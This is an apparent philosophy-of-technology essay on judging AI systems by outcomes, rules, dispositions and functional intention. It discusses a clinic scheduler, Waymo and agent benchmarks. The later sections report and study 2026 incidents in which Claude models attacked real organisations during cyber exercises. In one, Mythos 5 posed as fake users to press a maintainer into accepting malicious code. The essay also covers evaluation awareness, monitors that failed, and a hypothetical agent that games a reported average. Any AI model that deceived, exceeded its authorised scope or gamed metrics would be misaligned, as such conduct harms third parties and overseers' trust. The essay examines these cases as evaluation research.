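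| | Intentional | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A speed bump; a traffic controller | A pothole that makes cars slow down |
| Negative | Oil that somebody spills on purpose; a person posing as a police officer who signals drivers into danger | Oil that somebody spills by accident |

These labels apply only relative to a principle. A speed bump that makes a street safer might also delay ambulances. It is then a negative factor for getting patients to hospital quickly, and an accidental one, because nobody wanted the delay.

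Factors also differ in what they influence. An outcome-oriented factor contributes to a state of affairs, such as an injury or an unjust distribution of goods. A behaviour-oriented factor influences what somebody does, as the dashboard light influences the driver. The clinic's scheduling agent could be both. It contributed to two patients missing urgent care, and it also changed the receptionists' behaviour if they stopped checking referrals because the software seemed to be handling them.

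If nobody at the clinic or its supplier wanted urgent patients to wait, the agent is, in Brey's terms, an accidental negative factor. "Accidental" sounds too mild for an agent that would do the same every week. Brey's category depends entirely on what designers and users intended, so it does not cover functional intentions. These are aims that people ascribe to a system because of how its behaviour adjusts, whether or not a human chose them.

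Structural ethics aims to analyse how a network produces moral outcomes, evaluate the network and its parts, and prescribe better arrangements. Brey analyses the seat belt by tracing one driver's good behaviour back through the car, its engineers, the police and the safety advocates who pressed for the rules. Brey's example of evaluation is a system of surveillance cameras in a public place. Judging how well it protects privacy requires looking at the hardware and software, the operators and the protocols they follow, and whether outsiders can get into the room that holds the recordings. One might then prescribe better software, more training, or a lock on the door. One can also study the software alone, across all the networks that might use it. Brey calls this "artifact ethics".

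Individual and structural ethics differ most in their remedies. Individual ethics usually leads to a moral appeal, which means telling a person that they did wrong and asking them to change. The remedy in structural ethics is to redesign the network by adding, removing or rearranging its parts. The distinction isn't absolute, since Brey notes that societies sometimes "redesign" people through involuntary treatment, or lock them up. Responsibility stays with the humans in the network.

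Brey's classification labels a factor as positive or negative but does not measure how positive or negative it is. A clinic choosing between two scheduling policies needs to know how much better or worse each one is.

### Putting a value on a trajectory

We can write a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ)

Here s₀ is the starting situation, a₀ is the system's first action, s₁ is the situation that follows, and so on. A value function V assigns each trajectory a number, higher for better. The number can depend on anything in the sequence, including the order of events, and not just on the final situation.

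A policy, π, is the system's way of choosing an action in each situation. One policy can produce many trajectories, because patients cancel and referrals arrive unpredictably. To value the policy, we average over the trajectories it might produce and weight each by its probability:

V(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · V(τ)

Nobody knows all these probabilities, so an evaluator runs the policy many times and averages the results. The formula is the same whether π is a neural network, a printed list of instructions or a receptionist tossing a coin.

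Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients on its list and compares two policies. Under policy A they wait 12 days on average, and two urgent cases miss the care they need. Under policy B they wait 14 days on average, and no urgent case misses care. Let w be the number of patient-days of ordinary waiting that are as bad as one missed urgent case. The total cost of each policy, which is its value with the sign reversed, is then

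cost(A) = 1,000 × 12 + 2w = 12,000 + 2w

cost(B) = 1,000 × 14 = 14,000

The two costs are equal when w = 1,000. Below that, A is better, and above it, B is.

| Weight of a missed case (w) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13,000 | 14,000 | A |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 22,000 | 14,000 | B |

The clinic's records show how long people waited and who missed care, but the evaluator must choose w, which is a moral judgment. Setting w at 1,000 means that one missed urgent case is as bad as making 500 people wait two days longer. If a missed case can mean a death, most people would probably set w far higher, which makes B clearly better. But a clinic that picks A because its average wait looks better is acting as though w were below 1,000, even if nobody there has thought about it.

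Adding up the days ignores who does the waiting. If the longest waits under B all fall on people who depend on buses, the total is the same as if everyone shared them. An evaluator can add a penalty for unequal waits, but choosing its weight is another moral decision.

Some people will refuse to choose any w because they think no amount of ordinary waiting could justify leaving an urgent patient without care. This view is reasonable, but it replaces the weight with a prohibition. The prohibition needs careful wording because any policy, including B, will eventually miss an urgent case if the clinic runs it for long enough.

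### Rules that need no mind

A rule forbids a set F of the possible trajectories, and a run breaks the rule when τ ∈ F. Suppose the clinic's rule is that no urgent patient may wait more than two days while somebody with a routine complaint gets an appointment. An auditor can check this against the appointment log without knowing what sort of software made the bookings. A run can also break the rule when every step looks harmless, for example if the agent moves an urgent patient back by half a day five times.

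We can therefore judge a system by rules as well as by effects, even if it isn't a moral agent. If an AI agent leaves an urgent patient waiting for a week and the alarming rash turns out to be nothing, the delay has done no harm, but the agent has still broken the rule. We are then judging that it failed, not that it did wrong in Semler's strict sense.

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computer agents with stockbrokers and lawyers, who act for a client within a role. A client can sue a broker who falls below a certain standard of diligence or exceeds the broker's authority. Johnson and Powers suggest developing standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts the agents into operation. For the clinic, diligence might mean reading the referral letter before moving a patient, and authority might mean never cancelling an appointment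 that a doctor made.

Engineers already work with rules of this form. Sifakis defines a safety property as a requirement that a system never enter certain dangerous states, and says people can define such properties from observed behaviour alone. But Sifakis objects to calling breaches of these requirements ethical failures, and gives the example of a process scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which program gets the processor next. If the scheduler never gives one program a turn, it is unfair in a technical sense, but Sifakis thinks it would be absurd to call it unethical.

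That does sound absurd, but this seems to be because a program that never gets a turn loses nothing that matters to it. The clinic's agent might use almost the same procedure, but its queue contains people, and one of them could die. We can call the clinic's queue morally unfair without supposing that its scheduler has any more of a mind than the one that schedules programs.

Some moral rules don't work this way. Lying, for instance, involves saying what one believes to be false, so a record of someone's statements isn't enough to show whether they lied.

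### Waymo on streets and freeways

In November 2026, two apparently conflicting verdicts on Waymo, a driverless taxi company, were in the news together. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported both the company's safety record and California's decision to bar its cars from freeways.

Waymo's safety record is a way to judge its cars by their effects. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so if a drunk driver hits one of its cars and somebody gets hurt, the crash is included. This makes sense for measuring how many people get hurt, though it would be a strange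 way to assign blame.

The human injury rate is partly an estimate, because police never hear about many crashes. Waymo raised it to allow for the roughly 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the injury rate for Waymo's cars would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

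On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. One of the incidents behind the order occurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that neither incident had caused an injury or a collision.

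Both verdicts could be correct. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and its human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it offers no evidence about how the cars drive near a freeway construction site. The order could also be justified even if nobody had been hurt. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into places where people were working, which is still a judgement about effects, though expected ones rather than past ones.

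California's general rules for driverless cars are a purer case of judging by rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises regulations the state adopted in April, which let police send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The regulations also let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside must leave. Officials can tell whether a car was in the closed area from its position, without considering how it made its decisions.

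The authorities responded with redesign and restriction. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that after incidents in April and May, Waymo stopped using freeways for a while and recalled the software in 3,871 cars. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier corrective actions. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A human driver who kept entering closures might also be reprimanded, but here the authorities could reprimand only the company, whose earlier attempts at redesign hadn't worked.

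### Scoring AI agents for harm

Researchers also score the sequences of actions that AI agents take in simulated settings. An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with 572,322 scenes, according to *BELLS* (2024), and has labels for the harm that actions do. An agent plays for points and achievements, and the evaluators add up the labels along its path.

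*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three scores for an agent's behavior. The first counts the scenes in which the agent breaks a moral principle, such as those against stealing, killing or spying. The second, called "disutility", counts the scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off. The third measures the physical, economic or social power the agent gains, averaged over several runs.

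*AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original results as showing that agents that learned by trial and reward without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. Mujtaba and colleagues found the same pattern in ten of the games. They used a scale on which an agent that acts at random scores 100 for violations. That agent earned 12.0 points, while an agent trained only for reward scored 162 for violations and earned 29.7 points. They also tested a version from Pan and colleagues with an "artificial conscience", a second model that predicts which actions are harmful so that training can penalise them. This version scored 106 for violations and still earned 27.7 points.

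This is a conscience only in the weak sense. The size of the penalty depends on a list of weights, one for each type of harm, which play the same role as w at the clinic. The benchmark's counting method also has hidden weights. Mujtaba and colleagues define disutility as the number of scenes in which the agent's action leaves others worse off, so insulting a shopkeeper counts as much as burning down a village.

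Some of the labels, including "deception" and "intending harm", seem to require a mind. This is less of a problem in a game, where the story can supply the motive, than outside fiction, where no author has specified one. If the game's text makes clear that the hero is tricking a guard, an annotator can label the action as deception without deciding whether the program playing the hero meant to deceive anyone.

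Later tests have moved from stories to agents that use software tools. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a shift from judging an agent's replies to checking the full record of what it did, often against hard-coded rules for each task. Even then, the result depends on how violations are scored. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if the agent carries out even one action that violates a safety criterion. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tests agents in simulated economies, instead measures the share of executed actions that violate a constraint. An agent that makes one forbidden payment in 100 actions fails the first test but has a violation rate of only 1% on the second. Which score is more sensible depends on how bad the payment was.

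Code can check some rules automatically, such as whether an agent deleted a file. Other rules require interpretation, and the researchers often use another AI model to judge those. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* withholds the agent's hidden reasoning from its judge, so the verdict is based on observable conduct. AI judges also make mistakes. In a check of the judge in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, agreement was lowest (77.1% of 35 cases) in a category called "euphemistic understatement", where the judge tended to miss violations.

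Evaluations also differ in how they get from single steps to a verdict on the whole. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) has a model infer the consequence of each of an agent's actions on a phone, then combines the results into one judgement of safe or unsafe. The model doesn't receive the user's request, so an agent that leaks private information gets no credit for following instructions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) has human annotators rate the whole trajectory from 0, for totally ethical, to 5, for "completely unethical and exploitative", and identify the steps at fault.

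### The longer course of AI development

People judge the direction of AI development in much the same way. Here the states are the conditions of whole societies, and the actions are those of many companies, governments and users. Someone who thinks AI development is going badly is comparing its course with others it might have taken, and needn't believe that it has a conscience. They may also think some courses are unacceptable whatever their benefits, such as any in which people permanently lose the ability to correct the systems they have built. These courses belong to F, as defined for the clinic. The evidence is much weaker than in the clinic's case, because a clinic can try a policy for a year and take averages. AI development can't be rerun, so estimates of where it might lead depend heavily on argument and analogy.

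### What a trajectory leaves out

A trajectory records what a system did, but may not show whether the system recognised that it could have acted differently. Sifakis gives the example of an agent that runs a red light. It may not know the rule, or it may know it but put another goal first. Its path through the junction is the same in both cases, and Sifakis argues that telling them apart requires access to the agent's knowledge and reasoning.

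The same problem could arise at the clinic. Suppose two scheduling agents produce identical logs. One never receives any information about urgency. The other correctly identifies every urgent patient but moves their appointments back anyway, because it gives more weight to full hours. Both get the same score and break the same rules. But better information about urgency might fix the first agent and would not change the second, so even an evaluator who cares only about effects has reason to find out which one the clinic has.

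The records of today's AI agents often contain more than a car's path does. *AgentCanary* (2026) argues that a complete record of a run lets evaluators examine how the agent perceived a risk and what alternatives it considered. *The Shadow Self* (2026) records separately whether an agent considered a risky action in its written reasoning and whether it took that action. It counts every agent that took the action as having considered it because agents of this type "often" do so first, though that leaves room for exceptions. Written reasoning is better evidence than a bare list of actions, but it can be incomplete. The clinic's agent might write only that it is filling a gap on Tuesday morning, whether or not the urgency of the patient it moved affected the decision.

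## When effects are not enough: aims, deception and dispositions

Evaluators of AI agents look past outcomes because a harmless run can come from a system that would do harm elsewhere. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, put eight AI models through simulated cybersecurity exercises to see which would attack outsiders who had no part in the task. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But judging by their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because of practical obstacles. In a separate experiment, the researchers had models take over an attack already under way. GPT-5.5 frequently carried on with it, and Opus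 5.5 didn't.

Both models have a perfect record if they are scored by the attacks delivered in the exercises. But they seem to differ in disposition, meaning what each would do across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not occurred. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts capability tests, which measure what a model can do, with alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. The institute calls the second task "a significantly harder scientific problem".

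One difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Evaluators would like "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, suspected a test more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the newer models' better conduct came from better alignment.

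### Care as a disposition

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, ask whether an AI system could be kind or compassionate. They treat compassion as "a standing disposition", a set of truths about what the system would do in different circumstances. Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent puts an urgent patient first on Monday, perhaps because the patient's surname begins with A. On their account, the agent shows care only if it would put the patient first even if the patient had missed six appointments, nobody checked the list, or doing so made the clinic's figures look worse.

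They think this question makes little sense for simpler technologies. A hammer doesn't respond to its surroundings, so at most we can ask whether somebody designed it with care.

Philosophers dispute whether artefacts can really have goals and intentions, and Gabriel and Ghazavi say their view is compatible with either answer. This seems right. Whether the agent would put the patient first when nobody checks is a fact about its behaviour, and that fact is the same whether a mind or a table of numbers explains it. So we can call the agent callous, in this sense, without deciding whether it has a mind.

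Their idea comes from virtue ethics, the tradition of judging people by their character, in which virtue usually requires more than behaviour. A compassionate person notices suffering, is troubled by it and helps for that reason. A system with only the right pattern of behaviour has only part of the virtue. That part may be all a manager needs to consider when choosing scheduling software, but a patient who wants somebody to care about them may reasonably feel that something is missing.

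### The intentional stance

Nobody could list everything a system would do in every circumstance, so people summarise its behaviour by describing its aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which bases predictions on a thing's mechanism, and the design stance, which bases them on what somebody built it to do. A person playing against a chess program can't follow its circuits, but can assume that it knows the rules and is trying to win, and so predict that it will take an undefended queen. Gabriel and Ghazavi think the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand AI systems.

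It doesn't follow that the chess program really wants to win. The dispute is partly about where intentionality comes from. A speed bump's intentionality derives only from its makers, but Searle held that human thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, meaning they are about things without anybody having to use or interpret them. A memory of Paris, for example, is about Paris without needing a user, unlike a map, which is about Paris because people use it that way.

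Dennett rejected the contrast. In one of his examples, a vending machine built to accept American quarters goes to Panama, where a local coin of the same size also works. The internal state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought human intentionality is derived too, because the brain's states get their meaning from what natural selection shaped them to do.

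Learning systems are harder to classify than the speed bump. Gabriel and Ghazavi, following Dennett, say that such a system can develop without depending directly on its creators, and that its internal states may have a meaning for it that its creators don't know about. If the clinic's agent learned on its own to treat three missed appointments as a warning sign, no designer gave that signal its meaning. A follower of Searle can still say that the signal means nothing to the agent. Both sides can agree on what the agent does when circumstances change, and a definition of intention can be based on that behavior.

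### A test for intention

Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer such a definition. Roughly, a system intends an effect if it would act differently were its action no longer to bring that effect about. Applied to a system that researchers can run repeatedly, the test has four steps:

1. Pick something the system does, and an effect that might be the point of doing it.
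2. Change the situation so that the action no longer has this effect. Leave everything else alone, and make sure the system has information about the change.
3. Run the system many times in both situations.
4. Compare how often it takes the action.

In symbols, let *m* be the information the system has, *a* the action and *E* the effect, and let *m′* be the same information except that *a* no longer leads to *E*. The quantity to look at is

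P(a | m) − P(a | m′)

If this is well above zero, *E* was at least part of why the system did *a*. In their formal definition, Ward and colleagues ask the slightly different question of whether another choice would have served the system just as well if *E* were guaranteed to happen anyway.

Suppose the clinic reports the average wait of the patients it sees each month. Of the 20 patients due this month, 18 have waited 10 days, and two, who have often missed appointments, have waited 40. The average would be (18 × 10 + 2 × 40) ÷ 20 = 13 days. If the agent postpones those two until next month, the reported average falls to 10 days, although nobody gets care any sooner.

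The agent seems to be postponing the two patients to lower the reported average. The clinic can test this by including everyone who is still waiting in the report and giving the agent the new definition, so that postponing the two patients no longer lowers the average. If the agent stops postponing them, its aim was to lower the reported figure. If it continues, there must be another explanation. Perhaps it is keeping the doctors' hours full by avoiding people who might not turn up, or perhaps it has learned a fixed habit from old records. The clinic can help separate these two explanations by providing free transport that gets every patient to the clinic.

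| Why the agent postpones the two patients | The report starts counting them | Every patient starts turning up |
|---|---|---|
| To lower the reported average | It stops | It carries on |
| To keep the doctors' hours full | It carries on | It stops |
| Out of a learned habit | It carries on | It carries on |

This test can mislead when an agent has two aims. If the agent aims for both a low average and full hours, and either aim is enough to make it postpone people, it will keep postponing them after each separate change and appear to act from habit. The clinic has to make both changes at once to tell whether the agent is acting from habit or pursuing both aims.

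The same method distinguishes what the agent aims at from what it merely brings about. Suppose a neighbouring clinic starts taking in every urgent patient the agent postpones, so that nobody misses care any more. The agent will probably postpone them just as often. If it does, the missed care was never its aim, just as civilian deaths are not the aim of the tactical bomber. But then the agent also behaves the same whether or not people miss care. We can therefore test the complaint that the agent "did not care who paid for it", which seemed at first to apply only to someone capable of being callous.

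### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

In three of these incidents, the models did similar things for very different reasons. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. An internal research model checked at length and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, then stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

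Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with altered information. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead. Clearer evidence that the target was real made little difference to Mythos 5 until it was unambiguous. The research model had looked the best of the three, but it continued attacking in most replays. It may have stopped in the original run by luck, which is a good reason not to infer a disposition from one run.

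In July, Mythos 5 was also responsible for the most serious behaviour in a separate incident at UK AISI. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose developers were not involved in the exercise. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

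UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm, so someone who judged the incident only by its effects would have little to report. The paper still treats it as a serious failure of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Because this definition depends on how reliably a model behaves, calling the incident an alignment failure is a judgement about the model's disposition.

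Both organisations replayed the attack in simulation. The model resumed from a summary of earlier work, to which UK AISI added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives Anthropic's results. The table combines the two sets of replays.

| Where the replay started | What the researchers changed | How often Mythos 5 attacked or carried on |
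|---|---|---|
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | Nothing | 83% |
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | The model's own earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | 13% |
| Just before the model submitted the code (UK AISI) | 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| Just before the model submitted the code (UK AISI) | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | 98% |
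| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | 95% |

UK AISI's main result is that telling the model its target was real did not lower the attack rate. There were only 25 replays at the highest level of clarification, so the true rate could be as low as about 89%, which is still very high. But in Anthropic's early replays, before the attack began, a mention of possible harm in the model's own reasoning prevented most attacks. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". The experiments also changed different things, and a thought about harm in the model's own reasoning may carry more weight than a fact in a summary. Either way, it is too simple to say that Mythos 5 is disposed to ignore harm to real people.

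### Disposition and guilt

The replays support the claim that once Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, its attack no longer depended on whether the target was real, but they don't suggest that it wanted to hurt anybody. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to complete the task, though they say its motive is difficult to analyse. In terms of the clinic example, the model resembled an agent that postpones patients whether or not they miss care.

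A model's dispositions don't settle whether it was guilty of anything, even if we suppose that a model could be. Imagine an actor who fires what he thinks is a stage pistol and kills a colleague. We later discover that he hated the colleague and would have fired even if he had known the gun was loaded. We would think much worse of him, but his willingness to kill doesn't mean he knew the gun was loaded.

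UK AISI has the same problem with Mythos 5. Soon after the incident, its researchers were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The replays made the model's statements about simulation a less plausible explanation for the attack, but they couldn't show what, if anything, the model had understood in July.

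The model's answers to direct questions look more incriminating than they are. In many situations where Mythos 5 attacked, it also stated, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In this respect it resembles Semler's psychopath, who knows that an act is wrong but doesn't see this as a reason to stop. However, the researchers asked these questions in separate runs. As Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out, the model did not receive a warning and then continue in every trial. Its training may have taught it to answer questions about harm well without influencing its behavior as much in the middle of a long task, as Järviniemi and colleagues tentatively suggest.

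People can decide whether to give such a model internet access without deciding whether it is guilty. After the incident, UK AISI publicly committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. That commitment was sensible regardless of what Mythos 5 had understood.

### "A severe form of dishonesty"

The model posed as a human user and then invented a second person to vouch for its code. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic went beyond discussing risk and called this conduct towards the maintainers "a severe form of dishonesty".

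Dishonesty is more than saying something false. A stopped clock gives the wrong time without being dishonest, so the phrase commits Anthropic to saying that the falsehoods had a purpose, presumably to get the maintainers to accept the code. Researchers could test this claim about functional intention by replaying the run with a maintainer who has already accepted the change. If the model still invents a supporter, it isn't doing so to persuade anyone.

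The phrase also implies that the statements were false according to the model's own information. The model had created the second account itself, so it had the information that its supporter didn't exist, whatever it took the maintainer to be.

The charge of dishonesty still depends partly on what Mythos 5 took the maintainer to be. A poker player who bluffs isn't dishonest, and neither is someone who lies to a character in a game. If Mythos 5 had really thought everyone involved was part of an exercise, it would be strange to call its emails dishonest. In July, Anthropic gave a similar explanation of the other incidents, saying that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The withdrawal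 makes the charge of dishonesty much more plausible.

It is less clear that the phrase implies blame. Anthropic judged the overreach in the July incident somewhat less severe than in one of the earlier cases, partly because the model had tried permitted methods first and a mistake in its instructions had made them very unlikely to work. This resembles an argument for reducing blame, but it can also be a point about disposition, because a model that attacks only after everything else has failed is less dangerous than one that attacks at the first opportunity. Anthropic also used the sort of remedies one applies to a product, adding tests and monitoring and working on the training environments. In Watson's terms, the phrase comes close to attributing the conduct to the model, but it does not require holding the model to account.

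### The chimpanzee objection

A year before these incidents, another group at UK AISI had warned about this kind of vocabulary. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers who raised these animals were fond of them, recorded the most impressive moments and had little idea what signs chance alone would produce. Nim, a chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Herbert Terrace, used 16 signs in his longest "sentence", to beg for an orange. When Terrace went back through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

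Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research, including anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague theory. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism, and described the result as scheming. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to avoid "unwarranted mentalistic language". They also want better methods, because they think the risks might be real.

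Not every ascription of an aim is "unwarranted". Terrace's deflationary explanation, that Nim had learned that producing lots of signs brought food or tickles sooner, also ascribes an aim to Nim. It was better than the original explanation because the aim was simpler and it fitted the recordings. The functional test encourages the same discipline, since anyone applying it must compare situations and consider a learned habit as a rival explanation.

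The work on Mythos 5 meets many of these demands. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence systematically, counted the results and compared several models. They also identified 15 bad arguments in the models' answers, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, although it had been released in June 2026. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", in quotation marks.

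Even so, much of their evidence consists of the model's own words. Summerfield and colleagues had pointed out that researchers dispute whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reaches its answers. According to Tech Times UK, the institute cautions that the reasoning may have caused the attack or merely justified a strategy the model was already following. "Motivated reasoning" is therefore safest as a name for a pattern in which the model's conclusions fit the needs of the task better than they fit the evidence.

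### What does a model believe?

Deception raises a further difficulty because it depends on belief as well as aim. Some researchers hope to build tools that detect when a model is being deceptive, for instance from its internal activity. To test these tools, they need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples, partly because calling a statement deceptive usually means saying what the model believes.

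Mythos 5 shows how hard that can be. Anthropic found that during the incident it assessed in September, the model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated. Separate copies of the model shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the history, were much more likely to read it as real. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. In several other models, Järviniemi and colleagues found a large gap between words and conduct when they asked whether a real person would be harmed, but little or no gap when they asked whether the maintainer was real.

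One reply is to define belief functionally as well, so that a system believes whatever it treats as true when it acts. The clinic's agent would believe that a patient is urgent if it treats her the way it treats urgent patients. This works when different beliefs lead to different actions, but it doesn't help with Mythos 5, which noted in several places that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

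Researchers can also create clearer examples of deception by instructing a model to lie, because they then know that the statement is false and why the model made it. But such a model is complying with a request, and a detector that recognises this kind of compliance may miss a model that misleads people for purposes of its own.

Monitoring can be useful without an account of belief. UK AISI discovered the mismatch between what Mythos 5 said and what it did without deciding which showed its real belief. Reading a model's reasoning can even make monitoring worse. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the same behaviour reliably.

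### Moral agency by the back door

If a system can have aims, be indifferent to harm and behave dishonestly, it may seem that we have been treating it as a moral agent all along. Semler requires that a being that can do wrong be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts. Functional intention seems to meet the first of these requirements.

Passing the functional test may not satisfy even Semler's requirement that behaviour arise from mental states, because the test leaves open whether the system has any. The test is also easy to pass. By the version in which the effect is guaranteed anyway, a thermostat heats a room in order to make it warm, because it turns the heating off when sunshine has already warmed the room. Yet nobody concludes that a thermostat can do wrong. Someone who agrees with Dennett might answer that this is all there is to having an aim, and that thermostats have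 very simple ones. Even so, having an aim doesn't amount to having a moral concept, since a chess program can aim at checkmate with no idea that losing might upset a child.

A harder objection is that the same method can be extended to morality. We could test whether a system changes what it does when an action would hurt someone, break a promise or treat people unfairly. A system that passed enough of these tests would respond to moral reasons in a functional sense, and anyone who accepts functional intentions would need a special reason to reject functional moral concepts. So this way of judging machines doesn't rule out that a future machine will be a moral agent.

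This doesn't assume that present AI systems are moral agents. An agent can aim to mislead people even if moral considerations have no effect on it. Mythos 5 came close to this in UK AISI's replays, where an explicit prohibition stopped most of its attacks but 16 clarifications about a real person stopped none. In Anthropic's early replays, however, a mention of possible harm did stop most attacks, which counts against generalizing from UK AISI's result. We can't tell from the attack rates whether the model was responding to a moral reason or to words that usually come before a refusal in its training.

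## How people judge machines and humans in experiments

The rule that we should judge tools by their effects and agents by their intentions resembles a claim in psychology about how people actually judge them. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, ran more than eighty experiments and concluded that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". Their data only partly support this conclusion, and experiments with newer AI systems have complicated it further.

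### The same story with two actors

Each experiment used a short story in two versions, one about a person and one about a machine, with everything else the same. In one story, a supermarket's driver or driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian. The experiments involved 5,904 people in the United States, with 150 to 200 judging each version. Each participant read only about people or only about machines, so they were not comparing the two. In most experiments, they rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was.

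Participants judged the driverless car more harshly than the driver, rating its action as more wrong and even more intentional, although a falling tree had set off the accident. But in stories about discrimination in hiring, promotion and university admissions, they judged a biased person more harshly than biased software. They also gave people more credit for correcting a bias than they gave machines.

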